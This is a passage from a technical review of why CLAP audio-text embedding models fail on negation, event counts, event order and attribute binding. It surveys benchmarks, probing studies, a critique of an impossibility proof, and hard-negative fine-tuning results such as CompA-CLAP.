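A more serious problem is that these tests may not measure understanding. The original captions contain almost no negations and the false ones contain several, so a model could pass by moving any caption with "no" or "not" away from all the songs. This shortcut would explain the failure to separate half-negated from fully negated captions. A model that used it would return poor results for a search like "guitar and bass, no drums". The evaluation can't rule out the shortcut because it has no true captions with exclusions.

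The same shortcut has appeared in ConCLIP, an image model trained on negated captions. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gives all negated captions nearly the same vector, regardless of what is negated. On Sammani and colleagues' short queries, ConCLIP's top result was correct 30.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the original CLIP.

More varied training data worked better for images. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on about 30 million captions with negated mentions of plausible but absent objects. Before fine-tuning, adding an exclusion to a query lowered recall at 5 by 6.8 points. Afterwards, it lowered recall by only 0.7 points, compared with 4.3 after the same training on ordinary captions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 39.2% to 47.3%. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training raised accuracy to 54.4%, but recall at 5 on ordinary captions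 fell from 58.5% to 54.2%.

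## Counting: how many times a sound occurs

The count of a sound is the number of separate times it occurs in a clip. It differs from the number of sources, because five barks can come from one dog or from five, and from total duration, because three short barks can last as long as one long bark. Vague plurals don't state a count. For example, *AudioTime* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) quotes an AudioCaps caption, "A vehicle approaches and blows a horn multiple times", which fits three blasts of the horn as well as six.

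Only sounds with a clear beginning and end can be counted. *When Scaling Fails* (2026), which uses a language model to write counting questions about audio, gives barks, gunshots and footsteps as countable sounds and wind and static as continuous ones. Some sounds can be counted in more than one way. *Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) gives the example of a train, which could count as one sound or as many clicks. In *PicoAudio* (2024), Xie, Xu and colleagues treat a burst of knocking or typing as one occurrence, so three quick knocks count as one. A test of counting therefore has to define one occurrence of each sound it uses.

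### Three short barks and one long bark

A thought experiment shows how a CLAP vector could confuse count with duration. Suppose an audio encoder divides a ten-second clip into 100 frames, gives every frame of barking the same vector $b$ and every quiet frame the same vector $q$, and then averages the frames. Three barks of 0.4 seconds fill 12 frames, and so does one bark of 1.2 seconds. In both cases the average is

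$$0.12\,b+0.88\,q$$

The two clips have the same vector, so any caption would score the same with both. Six short barks and a single bark of 2.4 seconds would both give $0.24\,b+0.76\,q$. The average changes with the number of barks only because more barks usually take more time. A model like this could appear to count in any test where the clips with more barks also have a longer total duration of barking.

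With a real encoder, averaging need not erase the count. The start of a bark sounds different from its middle, and three barks have three starts. If the first frame of each bark had its own vector $o$, the averages for the two clips would differ by $0.02\,(o-b)$. Each frame's vector can also depend on the frames around it, so it could encode that a bark is the third one. However, the information about the count may be a small part of the averaged vector, and the text encoder would have to represent "three times" in a matching way.

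Preparing the audio can also change the count. When Elizalde and colleagues trained the 2023 version of MS-CLAP, they cut a random seven-second segment from each longer clip. If a dog barks at seconds 1, 5 and 9, no such segment contains all three barks, but the caption still reads "three times". Software that repeats a short clip to fill a fixed length can turn one bark into several.

### Counting speakers

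Researchers have directly tested CLAP on counts much less often than on order or negation. Neither CompA nor Cheng and Lerch's music benchmark has count items, and no published test seems to change only the number in a caption, for example from "twice" to "five times". *Auffusion* (2024) reports that the CLAP score is a poor guide to how well generated clips match prompts with several sounds, but its raters counted how many of the named sounds were present, not how many times each one occurred.

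In 2022, Elizalde and colleagues ran the oldest test with numbers in the captions, which measured how well the original MS-CLAP counts speakers. The model had to match each LibriCount recording to a caption that stated a number from 0 to 10 followed by "persons speaking". It chose the right caption 17.9% of the time. Guessing would be right 9.1% of the time, because LibriCount has 572 recordings for each number, according to *TACNET* (2023).

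This result is clearly above chance, but it may involve very little counting. A model could score 18.2% by recognising every recording without speech and guessing among the other ten numbers for the rest. The best version reached 77.8% after supervised training on the task, so the audio encoder can learn to tell the numbers apart.

More training pairs did not help. The encoders of the 2023 MS-CLAP scored 25.4% after training on 119,000 pairs and 24.6% after training on 4.6 million. The choice of text encoder mattered more. With the same audio encoder and the same 119,000 pairs, GPT-2 gave 25.4%, RoBERTa 20.7% and the text encoder from CLIP 9.4%, which is about chance. These are single training runs, but they suggest that part of the difficulty comes from how the text encoder represents numbers. The results are also for counting sources. A model could estimate the number of speakers from how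 dense the overlapping speech sounds, but that would not help it count the barks of one dog.

### One clap, two claps or three

*Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can count events. It used 2,242 clips of 23 everyday sounds in 11 categories. Three of the sounds are single, double and triple claps. MS-CLAP compared each clip with 23 phrases, including "a single hand clap", "two hands clapping twice in quick succession" and "hands clapping three times in quick succession". A random choice among the 23 phrases would be right 4.3% of the time. A model that recognised clapping but could not count would be right on about a third of the clap clips.

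Abdoli and colleagues plot the errors for each sound but don't discuss the claps, and their summary figures combine all 23 sounds. The table compares those figures with the accuracy each system would reach if it found the right category as often as it actually did, then guessed among the sounds in that category. This guessing accuracy, in the last column, is calculated from the class sizes and assumes that a system recognises all categories equally well.

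| System | Right category | Right sound | Right sound if guessing within the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CLAP | 89.1% | 54.5% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 86.8% | 61.5% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 54.1% | 38% |
| Kimi-Audio | 71.8% | 40.8% | 35% |
| SSLAM | 88.4% | 40.1% | 43% |

MS-CLAP beat guessing within categories by about 11 points, and it could have gained all of them without counting. It would score about 55% if it always told a meow from a purr, a growl from a howl and boiling water from a whistling kettle, and guessed in every other category. But the total doesn't rule out some ability to count, because perfect clap counting with guesses everywhere else would give about 51%.

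The comparison with SSLAM is not evidence of counting. SSLAM chooses from AudioSet's labels, which include one for clapping but none for the number of claps, so all its answers on claps count as wrong. The same applies to doorbells, knocks and running water. Gemini and Kimi-Audio, language models that accept audio, chose from the same 23 options as CLAP, but their totals leave the same uncertainty about claps.

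Even a high score on the claps would be hard to interpret, because the three phrases differ in more than the number. Only one contains "two hands", and only the single-clap phrase lacks "in quick succession". Three claps also fill more of a clip than one, so a model could choose correctly from the amount of clapping.

*Repetition, Not Length* (2026) compares how speech generators render text that repeats the same material and control text of the same length that does not. From six repetitions upwards, the generators failed on the repeated text but rendered the controls almost perfectly, so length alone could not explain the errors.

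A test of CLAP could use a car horn, which can sound for almost any length of time. One clip would have a single short blast, another would have a single long blast, and the last would have three short blasts with the same total duration as the long one. The captions would be "a car horn sounds once" and "a car horn sounds three times". A model that counts should score the first caption higher for both single blasts, while one that relies on duration would score the long blast like the three short ones.

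### How an image model learned to count

Counting has also been studied in images, though those results may not carry over to sound. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP to tell captions with the correct number of objects from captions with a wrong number. They searched the 400 million captioned images in LAION-400M for captions containing a number from "two" to "ten", then used an object detector to check that each picture contained that many objects. About 200,000 images, or one in 2,000, remained.

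For each picture $i_k$ with caption $t_k$, they made a false caption $t'_k$ by changing only the number, so that "four parrots" might become "seven parrots". For $N$ such pictures, the additional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{count}}=-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(i_k,t_k)}}{e^{s(i_k,t_k)}+e^{s(i_k,t'_k)}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity between a picture and a caption. The loss depends only on how far the true caption leads the false one. Recognising parrots raises both similarities, so the model can reduce this loss only by responding to the number. The ordinary CLIP loss rarely creates this pressure, because a batch seldom contains the same objects in a different number. Paiss and colleagues trained on the sum of the two losses.

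CountBench has 540 pictures, each with nine captions that differ only in the number, so guessing would score 11.1%. Training with the checked pictures and the additional loss raised CLIP's accuracy from 31.7% to 75.9%. Accuracy reached only 44.3% with the checked pictures but without the loss, and 49.8% with the loss but unchecked pictures.

A smaller reproduction did not achieve similar results. Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, used about 2,000 counting pictures and batches of 5, compared with 200,000 pictures and batches of 32,768 in the original. After ten passes through the data, all eleven settings they tried scored below the untrained baseline of 27.5%.

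Their best result was 28.9%, from a model saved partway through training. It used a version of the loss that compares the true caption with captions giving each of the eight wrong numbers, and that gives more weight to rare numbers. The gain over the baseline was seven or eight pictures out of 540, which is well within chance variation. Each number from seven to ten had fewer than 20 training pictures, and the models rarely predicted the higher numbers. This suggests that the loss needs a lot of data, and it doesn't contradict the original result because the training was so much smaller.

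### What an audio version would need

The same loss could work with audio clips instead of pictures, using "a dog barks three times" as the true caption and "a dog barks five times" as the false one. Suitable recordings would be hard to find because captions rarely state a number, but researchers can make as many clips as they like for each count by placing recordings of single sounds on a timeline.

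The existing simulated datasets would only be a start. In AudioTime's 5,000 training clips for counting, each sound in a clip occurs 1.5 times on average. PicoAudio's 5,000 clips use 18 sounds, and any sound in a clip occurs one to three times. PicoAudio therefore has no examples of five barks, and AudioTime can have relatively few because its average is so low.

The clips would also need varied durations. If five barks always lasted longer than three, the model could tell true captions from false ones by measuring the total amount of barking instead of counting. Training would also have to use whole clips, since random cutting would make some of the true captions false. If pooling removes most of the information about count, the loss would have to change the audio encoder to preserve that information, or the model would need a different way of comparing sound with text. No published CLAP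 model appears to have been trained with a loss of this kind.

### How generator studies count sounds

AudioTime and PicoAudio were built for a related problem, getting generators to produce a sound the requested number of times. Both measure the result with a grounding model, a network that finds when a described sound starts and stops. *Text-to-Audio Grounding* (2021) describes the basic method, which compares the vector of each audio frame with the vector of a phrase such as "dog barking" to find when the sound is present.

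An invented example with a threshold of 0.5 shows why this can reveal a count that an average would hide:

| | Similarity to "dog barking" in seven successive frames | Average | Stretches above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short barks | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.41 | 3 |
| One long bark | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.41 | 1 |

The detector also relies on similarity, but it uses the sequence of values instead of a single combined score. It outputs a count, which researchers can compare directly with the number in the prompt. A CLAP score of 0.41 can't be read as a count, and a higher score could come from clearer barks or less background noise.

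Both studies average the difference between the requested and detected counts. For $N$ clips with $E$ sounds each, the error is

$$L_1^{\text{freq}}=\frac{1}{NE}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left|\text{requested}_{n,e}-\text{detected}_{n,e}\right|$$

If a prompt specifies three barks and one door slam, and the detector counts five barks and one slam, the error is (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. The table lists the published results, and a lower error is better.

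| | AudioTime | PicoAudio, one sound | PicoAudio, several sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated clips with the correct count | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| AudioLDM2 | 1.64 | 2.41 | 2.05 |
| Amphion | 1.47 | 2.06 | 1.85 |
| Make-An-Audio 2 | 1.42 | – | – |
| Tango 2 | 1.52 | – | – |
| PicoAudio | – | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Silence is a useful baseline because a silent clip misses every requested occurrence. Its error would be about 1.5 on AudioTime. On PicoAudio it would be about 1.8, if the test clips have the same mix of counts as the rest of PicoAudio's data. The ordinary generators did about as badly as silence on AudioTime and worse on PicoAudio. An error larger than the requested count can only come from too many occurrences, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' observation that these generators repeat sounds excessively.

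The first row shows the detector's own errors, since those clips contain exactly the requested number of sounds. A detector can miss a quiet bark or merge two that are close together. These errors are large enough to obscure small differences between good generators. When ten people rated how well the clips with one sound followed the requested count, PicoAudio averaged 4.92 and the correct clips averaged 4.90, although PicoAudio's error as measured by the detector was nearly twice that of the correct clips.

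Both projects still use CLAP, but only to identify sounds. For AudioTime, Xie and colleagues discarded recordings whose CLAP similarity to their label was below 0.3, to remove mistakes such as a person imitating a dog. PicoAudio uses a CLAP vector to specify which sound to generate. For the count, GPT-4 converts "a dog barks three times" into a list of times, such as "dog barking at 1-2, 3-4, 7-9", and the generator receives this list as a separate grid. Without the grid, the error for one sound rose from 0.54 to 1.25, even though the generator was trained on the same simulated clips. *PicoAudio2* (2025) also keeps a separate grid for timing.

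## Why sentence structure is lost

Researchers have blamed the training loss, the pooling of frames, the captions and the geometry of the shared vector space. Developers can change the first three, but if the geometry were at fault, no retraining would help as long as the score remained the cosine between two vectors.

### Keywords are enough for most batches

If no other caption in a batch names the same sounds, a model can achieve a low CLAP loss by matching sounds to keywords, and also representing the order of the sounds would not lower the loss further.

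In the earlier batch of three clips, the dog-and-car clip had similarities of 0.50 to its own caption, 0.10 to the caption about rain and 0.20 to the one about laughter. Suppose the batch also contains a fourth clip, in which the car comes first, with the caption "a car passes, then a dog barks". The table gives the penalty for matching the dog-and-car clip to its own caption, at a temperature of 0.1.

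| Batch | Model ignores order | Model scores the reversed caption 0.10 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Dog then car, rain, laughter | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| The same, plus car then dog | 0.727 | 0.362 |

Sensitivity to order makes no difference in the batch of three, but it halves the penalty in the batch of four.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, calculated how little ignoring structure can raise a model's loss, using a simplified loss that compares each correct caption with a single wrong one. Let $r$ be the rate at which the wrong caption has the same words in a different arrangement. Ignoring the arrangement then raises the loss by at most $r\log 2$, plus a term that is tiny if captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If $r$ is one in 10,000, the increase is at most about 0.00007, while a model that couldn't tell any captions apart would have a loss of 0.69. The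 increase is almost as small for a model that consistently prefers the wrong arrangement. The loss hardly penalizes such a bias, whatever causes it, which may be why some music models scored far below chance on swapped captions.

However, real batches contain many wrong captions. At the same rate of one in 10,000, a clip in a batch of 4,608, the largest used for LAION-CLAP, would be compared with 0.46 rearranged captions on average, and ignoring structure would increase the loss more. The true rate for CLAP's training data is unknown. Lo also shows that the best possible model under this loss does use structure, so the loss explains why a model can ignore structure but does not force it to.

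The evidence from trained models is mixed too. Lo measured how far swapping two attributes moved a caption's vector in 18 image-text models. The swap moved the vector a Euclidean distance of 0.32 in NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained with rearranged captions in its batches, compared with 0.24 in the CLIP model of the same size. But NegCLIP was also trained on different data, and SigLIP-large reached 0.32 without such captions.

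### Averaging frames can erase their order

Suppose a clip has two frames, one of barking with the vector $d$ and one of a passing car with the vector $c$. Their average is $\tfrac12(d+c)$ whichever comes first. Marking each frame's position doesn't necessarily help. If the encoder adds $p_1$ to the first frame and $p_2$ to the second, the averages for the two orders are still equal:

$$\tfrac12\big[(d+p_1)+(c+p_2)\big]=\tfrac12\big[(c+p_1)+(d+p_2)\big]$$

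To preserve event order, the encoder's vector for "dog at the start" has to be more than the sum of the vectors for "dog" and "at the start". Transformers can do this because their layers combine sound and position in more complicated ways than addition.

Wu and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the part of their model that turns a sequence into one vector. Their standard model passes the pooled audio through a small network. In the modified model, the audio encoder processes the clip in one-second chunks, and a two-layer Transformer with position markers combines the chunks. A second Transformer combines the words of the caption. Both models still compare one vector per clip with one vector per caption.

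They also made 50,000 extra training pairs by joining random AudioCaps clips end to end and linking their captions with words such as "before". The table shows how often a clip was closer to its true caption than to one with "before" and "after" swapped, and then recall at 10 on the ordinary retrieval tests.

| Model | Extra pairs | Before/after test | AudioCaps | Clotho | Clotho, 2022 challenge set |
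|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | None | about 50% | 79.8% | 50.5% | 47.7% |
| Transformer | None | 55% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 39.3% |
| Pooled | 50,000 | 51% | 79.0% | 50.0% | 47.3% |
| Transformer | 50,000 | 68% | 73.0% | 42.5% | 40.5% |

With 176 captions in the before/after test, guessing could plausibly produce 55% but not 68%. The extra pairs raised the Transformer's result by 13 points but did not improve the pooled model's. This gain also weakens the argument from the loss, because the Transformer learned something about order even though Wu and colleagues didn't put reversed captions in the batches.

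The Transformer was worse at ordinary retrieval, by 6 to 8 points even with the extra pairs. Wu and colleagues suggest that it needed more training data, since its recall improved with the extra pairs, and that order information helps with few of the test captions. They expect the Transformer to overtake the pooled model eventually, but their results don't show this.

Pooling also dilutes short sounds. A one-second bark makes up a tenth of the average for a ten-second clip and a three-hundredth for a five-minute recording. *SCLAP* (Kaloga and Kodrasi, 2026) trained a model to align the sequence of frames with the sequence of words. The model was better than CLAP at locating sounds, and its advantage grew as the sound took up less of the recording.

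The main weakness of Wu and colleagues' comparison is that it changes more than the pooling. The Transformer version adds layers for both text and audio, and its audio encoder receives shorter pieces. Changing only the audio side would show how much of the gain comes from how the model combines frames. Pooling alone probably doesn't explain LAION-CLAP's failures either, because the model's audio encoder is already a transformer that can mix information across time before pooling. It also can't explain why a model confuses "with thunder" and "with no thunder", which differ only in the text.

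### What captions leave out

A model can't learn what "before" means from captions that never use the word, and under 1% of Wu and colleagues' training captions use it. About 36,000 of the 123,000 captions were made by joining a recording's labels to its description, and a list of labels doesn't show the order of events. The share of captions made from labels is larger in LAION-CLAP, at about three-quarters of the clips when it trains on both of its main collections, and those labels come from AudioSet.

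Captions written by human listeners can also be too vague to teach a precise distinction. Xie and colleagues quote "A train blows its horn for a long time" as an example of how AudioCaps describes duration. A model could learn from this caption that the horn sounded for a long time, but not whether it lasted four seconds or eight.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) attributes such gaps to reporting bias, people's tendency to give only as much information as they think the reader needs. Someone describing a picture will write "a group of cats" unless it matters that there are six, and nobody writes "there are no parrots" under a picture of a dog and a cat.

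To measure it, they searched collections of image captions for relevant keywords and checked samples by hand. In LAION-2B, a web collection of about two billion images, they estimate that 1.7% of captions state a count that the picture shows, 0.2% describe a relation in time and 0.1% use a negation. They then tested 32 CLIP models trained on different amounts of this data. Larger models and more data barely helped with negation and didn't help with "before" and "after". Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

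Asking for the missing information worked better. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions:

| Captions out of 100 containing | Standard COCO instructions | Instructions that ask for this information |
|---|---|---|
| A count | 23 | 39 |
| A negation | 2 | 52 |
| A relation in time | 2 | 44 |

People can therefore supply these details, and audio researchers could try the same approach. There is less evidence that this would improve a model. Kamath and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, on two sets of about 26,000 examples. Increasing the share of counting examples from 6.9% to 39% raised the model's counting accuracy from 50.7% to 54.4%, a gain of about 19 questions out of 507.

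Reporting bias probably affects counts and absent sounds in audio captions in much the same way, but it is a weaker explanation for order. A photograph shows a single moment, so its caption rarely needs to mention time, but people who describe a recording often do. Wu and colleagues' pooled model and the one Oncescu and colleagues trained both stayed insensitive to order even after training on synthetic clips whose captions stated the order correctly. More examples therefore aren't enough by themselves, although the Transformer's improvement suggests that they help a model that can use them.

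### An impossibility proof and its weak step

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no training could give CLIP everything it needs. They set four conditions for a space in which images and captions are unit vectors and the score is a cosine:

- **Content.** An image is closer to a caption that names something in it than to one that names something absent. Changing an object's attribute moves the image's vector less than changing the object.
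- **Binding.** Giving an object an attribute brings its image closer to the word for that attribute, and images with the same objects and attributes in different pairings have different vectors.
- **Space.** Images with the same objects in different positions have different vectors, and images that share an arrangement are closer than those that don't.
- **Negation.** A caption is less similar to its own denial than to anything else, an image of a thing scores lower with the denial of that thing than with other captions, and two denials are more similar than the two things they deny.

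Their theorem states that a space that meets the condition on content can't meet any of the other three.

The proof for binding is easy to follow with instruments. Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors for a guitar and a piano, and let $a$ and $b$ be those for "distorted" and "clean". Kang and colleagues argue that the best vector for a scene with two objects points along the sum of the objects' vectors, because this makes it as close as possible to what is present and as far as possible from everything else. An attribute should shift an object slightly towards the attribute's word, so a distorted guitar becomes $x+pa$ and a clean piano $y+qb$, where $p$ and $q$ are small weights. (The rescaling to unit length doesn't affect the argument.) But then

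$$(x+pa)+(y+qb)=(x+qb)+(y+pa)$$

A distorted guitar with a clean piano has the same vector as a clean guitar with a distorted piano, so any given caption gets the same similarity score with both.

The argument is weak where it claims that the scene's vector has to be this sum. The condition on content only requires a scene to be closer to what it contains than to what it doesn't, and many vectors satisfy that. Let $s$ be the sum above, scaled to length 1, and let $e$ be a unit vector perpendicular to $s$ and to the vectors of all the single instruments and attributes. Suppose the clip and caption with the distorted guitar have the direction $s+0.1e$, and the swapped clip and caption have the direction $s-0.1e$. Each clip then has a similarity of 1 to its own caption and 0.98 to the other, and its similarity to each instrument falls by only half a percent. Kang and colleagues checked that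 adding random noise leaves the two pairings almost indistinguishable, but random noise doesn't consistently distinguish one pairing from the other, as $e$ does.

Lo proves more generally that, in a space with $N$ dimensions, vectors can be arranged so that every object in a scene ranks above every absent one, and every correct caption above every wrong one, as long as scenes have no more than $N/2$ objects. LAION-CLAP's 512 dimensions would allow up to 256 sounds in a clip. Any proof that binding is impossible therefore needs an extra assumption, such as the sum in Kang and colleagues' argument.

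The proof for negation, which Lo's result doesn't cover, has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues place "no thunder" exactly opposite "thunder". Two negations are then only as similar as the sounds they negate, which breaks the last part of the condition. A different placement satisfies all three inequalities. Suppose "thunder" and "wind" are perpendicular unit vectors, and $n$ is a third perpendicular unit vector shared by all negations. If "no thunder" is $0.8n-0.6\,\text{thunder}$ and "no wind" is built the same way, "no thunder" has a similarity of −0.6 to "thunder", 0 to "wind" and 0.64 to "no wind".

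CLAP also compares unit vectors by their cosine, so a valid theorem of this kind would apply to it. The assumption about sums may suit audio better than images, because a model that averages frames gives a clip of a dog followed by a car roughly the sum of the two sounds' vectors. In that case the cause is the pooling, which a developer can change, and not the geometry. Seki and colleagues' stereo model is practical evidence against impossibility, since it usually matched two sounds to their directions with one vector per clip. The four conditions also don't cover order in time, and Kang and colleagues don't address counting.

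Lo does find a limit for sentences with several levels of nesting, if a model builds the sentence's vector by repeatedly combining the vectors of its parts. With two parts at each level, the difference between a sentence and a rearranged version halves with every level. In simulations with 512 dimensions, only two levels stood out clearly from the noise. This limit could matter for long descriptions of music, but it probably doesn't explain why CLAP confuses "a dog barks, then a car passes" with its reverse.

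### Missing from the vectors, or lost in the comparison

CLAP could fail on a caption because the text or audio vector doesn't contain the structure, or because both contain it in forms that don't match. A linear probe can help tell these cases apart. It is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property, such as the colour of a cube, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, while the encoder stays unchanged.

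In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh trained such probes on synthetic pictures of two objects and on their captions. The probes had to predict each object's attribute, and were tested on pairings of object and attribute that never appeared in training. The researchers also had CLIP choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped.

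| Set of pictures | Probe on image vectors | Probe on text vectors | CLIP's choice of caption | CLIP's choice after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

The probes scored almost perfectly, while CLIP scored close to chance. The last column shows the results after the researchers multiplied the text vectors by a single matrix, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. Multiplying by a matrix can't add information about a caption that the caption's vector lacks, so the text vectors must already have contained the binding.

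The probe results are slightly weaker evidence of binding than they look, because part of a high score can come from other information. Random guessing scores 12% or 25%, depending on the set, but a bag of words would reveal which two attributes are present, and guessing between them would score 50%. Probes also scored 66% on image vectors and 85% on text vectors from encoders trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. CLIP's vectors scored higher than that.

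The matrix is stronger evidence, and it conflicts with Kang and colleagues' prediction that re-projecting CLIP's vectors wouldn't help. In their tests, fine-tuning CLIP or training a new scorer on its vectors left accuracy near chance, but those tests were about the positions of objects. The matrix also helped less with natural photographs, where it raised accuracy on swapped attributes from 63% to 69%.

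Even a small shift in the text vector can be enough for a probe to read the binding, as it is in CLIP. When two colours change places in a caption, Lo's distances for four versions of CLIP correspond to cosine distances of about 0.03 to 0.04. These are not much larger than the largest median shift among the music models, although the captions differ between the studies. Cheng and Lerch place the music models' failure in the text vector because swapping two instruments barely moves it.

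A probe can detect a swap that barely moves a caption's vector, because distance adds up the changes in every direction while a probe can rely on one. Suppose a swap always changes one number in the vector from 0.05 to −0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged. The cosine distance is only 0.005. If other changes of wording never move that number by more than 0.01, its sign always identifies the correct pairing, even when a paraphrase moves the vector much further in other directions. The CLAP score can use this difference only if the clip's vector differs in a matching way.

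Published probes of CLAP appear to cover only simpler properties than event order, negation, counts and attribute binding. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho, 2026) trained probes on LAION-CLAP's audio embeddings for five datasets of noise, speech and music. Linear probes explained 67% to 95% of the variation in reverberation time and 76% to 99% of the variation in loudness.

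Martel and colleagues then applied the probes for speech recordings to text vectors. The reverberation probe gave 0.82, 1.10 and 1.80 seconds for "slightly reverberant", "moderately reverberant" and "highly reverberant", which is a sensible order. Descriptions of loudness gave no consistent order, although the audio vectors represent loudness well. The researchers tried only a few phrases, but the result suggests that CLAP, like CLIP, can have information in one vector that the comparison doesn't use.

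A similar probe could test event order. The clips would contain the same pairs of sounds in both orders, and the probe would predict whether the dog came first, including when the dog is paired with sounds the probe wasn't trained on. A probe that detected only which sounds are present would then be right 50% of the time. A second probe would run the same test on captions, with "before" and "after" balanced so that the first sound mentioned is the first one heard in only half of them.

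If both probes succeeded, the problem would probably be the comparison, and a matrix like the one for CLIP might fix it without re-encoding a sound library. If order were readable from the frames but not from the clip's vector, pooling would be losing it. If the caption probe failed, the text encoder would need changing, perhaps only in its last layers, since Sammani and colleagues found negation easier to detect in the middle layers of CLIP's text encoder than in the late ones.

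A failed linear probe wouldn't prove that the information is missing. In Martel and colleagues' study, linear probes failed to recover the spectral centroid, a measure of how bright a sound is, on four of the five sets, but more flexible probes recovered it on all five.

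## Retraining CLAP with reordered captions

Ordinary training batches rarely contain a caption with the right words in the wrong order, so several teams have added such captions. For a clip with the caption "a dog barks, then a car passes", they supply "a car passes, then a dog barks" as a wrong caption and train the model to score it lower. Researchers call a wrong caption that closely resembles the right one a hard negative.

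The simplest version adds one term to the usual CLAP loss. For a clip $a$ with the true caption $t$ and the hard negative $t'$, it is

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s(a,t)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,t)/\tau}+e^{s(a,t')/\tau}}=\log\left(1+e^{-[s(a,t)-s(a,t')]/\tau}\right)$$

The penalty depends only on the gap between the two similarities, as in Paiss and colleagues' counting loss. If both captions have a similarity of 0.50 to the clip, the gap is zero and the penalty is log 2, or 0.693. If the reversed caption's similarity then drops to 0.40, the penalty at a temperature of 0.1 falls to $\log(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.313.

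The model can learn to score the correct caption above a hard negative in two ways. It can match the order of events in the caption to their order in the clip, or it can learn which wording is typical of hard negatives and score any caption with that wording lower, whatever the clip contains. The loss rewards both equally, so a model that does well on hard negatives may not have learned anything about order.

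### The two stages of CompA-CLAP

Ghosh and colleagues, who built the CompA benchmark, also trained a model called CompA-CLAP. They started with their own CLAP model, whose text encoder is Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions. They trained the CLAP model in the ordinary way on about 661,000 audio-text pairs, then fine-tuned it in two stages.

The first stage needed recordings of several sounds with captions that give their order correctly. The team had GPT-4 turn AudioSet Strong's start and end times into sentences, which two annotators corrected. This produced about 110,000 captioned clips, and the team added the clips with several sounds from AudioCaps and Clotho. GPT-4 also wrote the hard negatives by reordering the events, changing the preposition or swapping what two sources do. For example, "Men speaking then sneezing" became "Men sneezing then speaking".

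Each clip then had to pick its own caption from the captions in the batch and $K=3$ hard negatives $t'_{ik}$:

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{s(a_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(a_i,t_j)/\tau}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s(a_i,t'_{ik})/\tau}}$$

Each reordered caption is used as a negative only for its own clip, not for the other clips in the batch. The text-to-audio half of the loss, which trains the model to match each caption to its clip, has no hard negatives, because those would have to be recordings of the same sounds in a different order.

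In the second stage, the team made about 251,000 clips by joining or overlaying up to four single sounds from a pool of about 500,000. Because a program assembled each clip, it could also write captions for parts of the clip. If a hammer and a jet engine overlap and crackling follows, the true captions are "Hammer and Jet engine and then Crackle", "Jet engine and then Crackle" and "Hammer and Jet engine". False captions include "Crackle and then Jet engine". A clip can have up to seven true captions and seven false ones. The loss averages the clip's similarity over all its true captions, so the model learns from each relation separately instead of from one complicated sentence.

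These templates use "and" only for sounds that overlap, so "Jet engine and Crackle" counts as false for this clip, though most listeners would probably accept it. Training on such captions could teach CLAP a rule that holds for the templates but not for ordinary English.

### How much the new losses contributed

The table shows Ghosh and colleagues' results on CompA, with the corrected chance level for the group score on order. The second row is their own CLAP model before any fine-tuning with hard negatives.

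| | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attributes: text | Attributes: audio | Attributes: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 24.0% | 9.3% | 5.5% | 34.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Their own CLAP | 33.8% | 15.8% | 11.5% | 42.4% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| First stage only | 38.0% | 33.5% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Second stage only | 36.3% | 31.5% | 20.2% | 39.3% | 17.7% | 11.4% |
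| Both stages (CompA-CLAP) | 40.7% | 35.6% | 33.9% | 44.3% | 22.5% | 15.1% |
| Random similarities | 19.7% | 19.7% | 12.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |

Comparing CompA-CLAP with LAION-CLAP overstates the effect of the new losses. CompA-CLAP's text score for order is 16.7 points higher, but 9.8 of those points were already present before the fine-tuning. Most of the improvement in the audio and group scores, however, came with the fine-tuning. The group score rose from 11.5% to 33.9%, and each stage contributed.

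The first-stage gain probably comes from the hard negatives rather than new captions, because the team's own CLAP had already trained on about 108,000 captioned clips from AudioSet Strong. Fine-tuning a version on the same clips without hard negatives would have shown whether this is true. The second stage added both new clips and a new loss, so its gain could come from either.

The fine-tuning barely helped with attributes. The group score rose by 0.4 points, less than one item out of 200, to 15.1%, which is still below chance. Either stage alone lowered the score. The paper reports that CompA-CLAP improves on CLAP by about 10% to 28% on both benchmarks, but for attributes this holds only against older CLAP models. Synthetic audio, which makes up about a quarter of the attribute benchmark, doesn't explain the poor result, because CompA-CLAP's group score on that part is slightly higher,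 at 17.1%.

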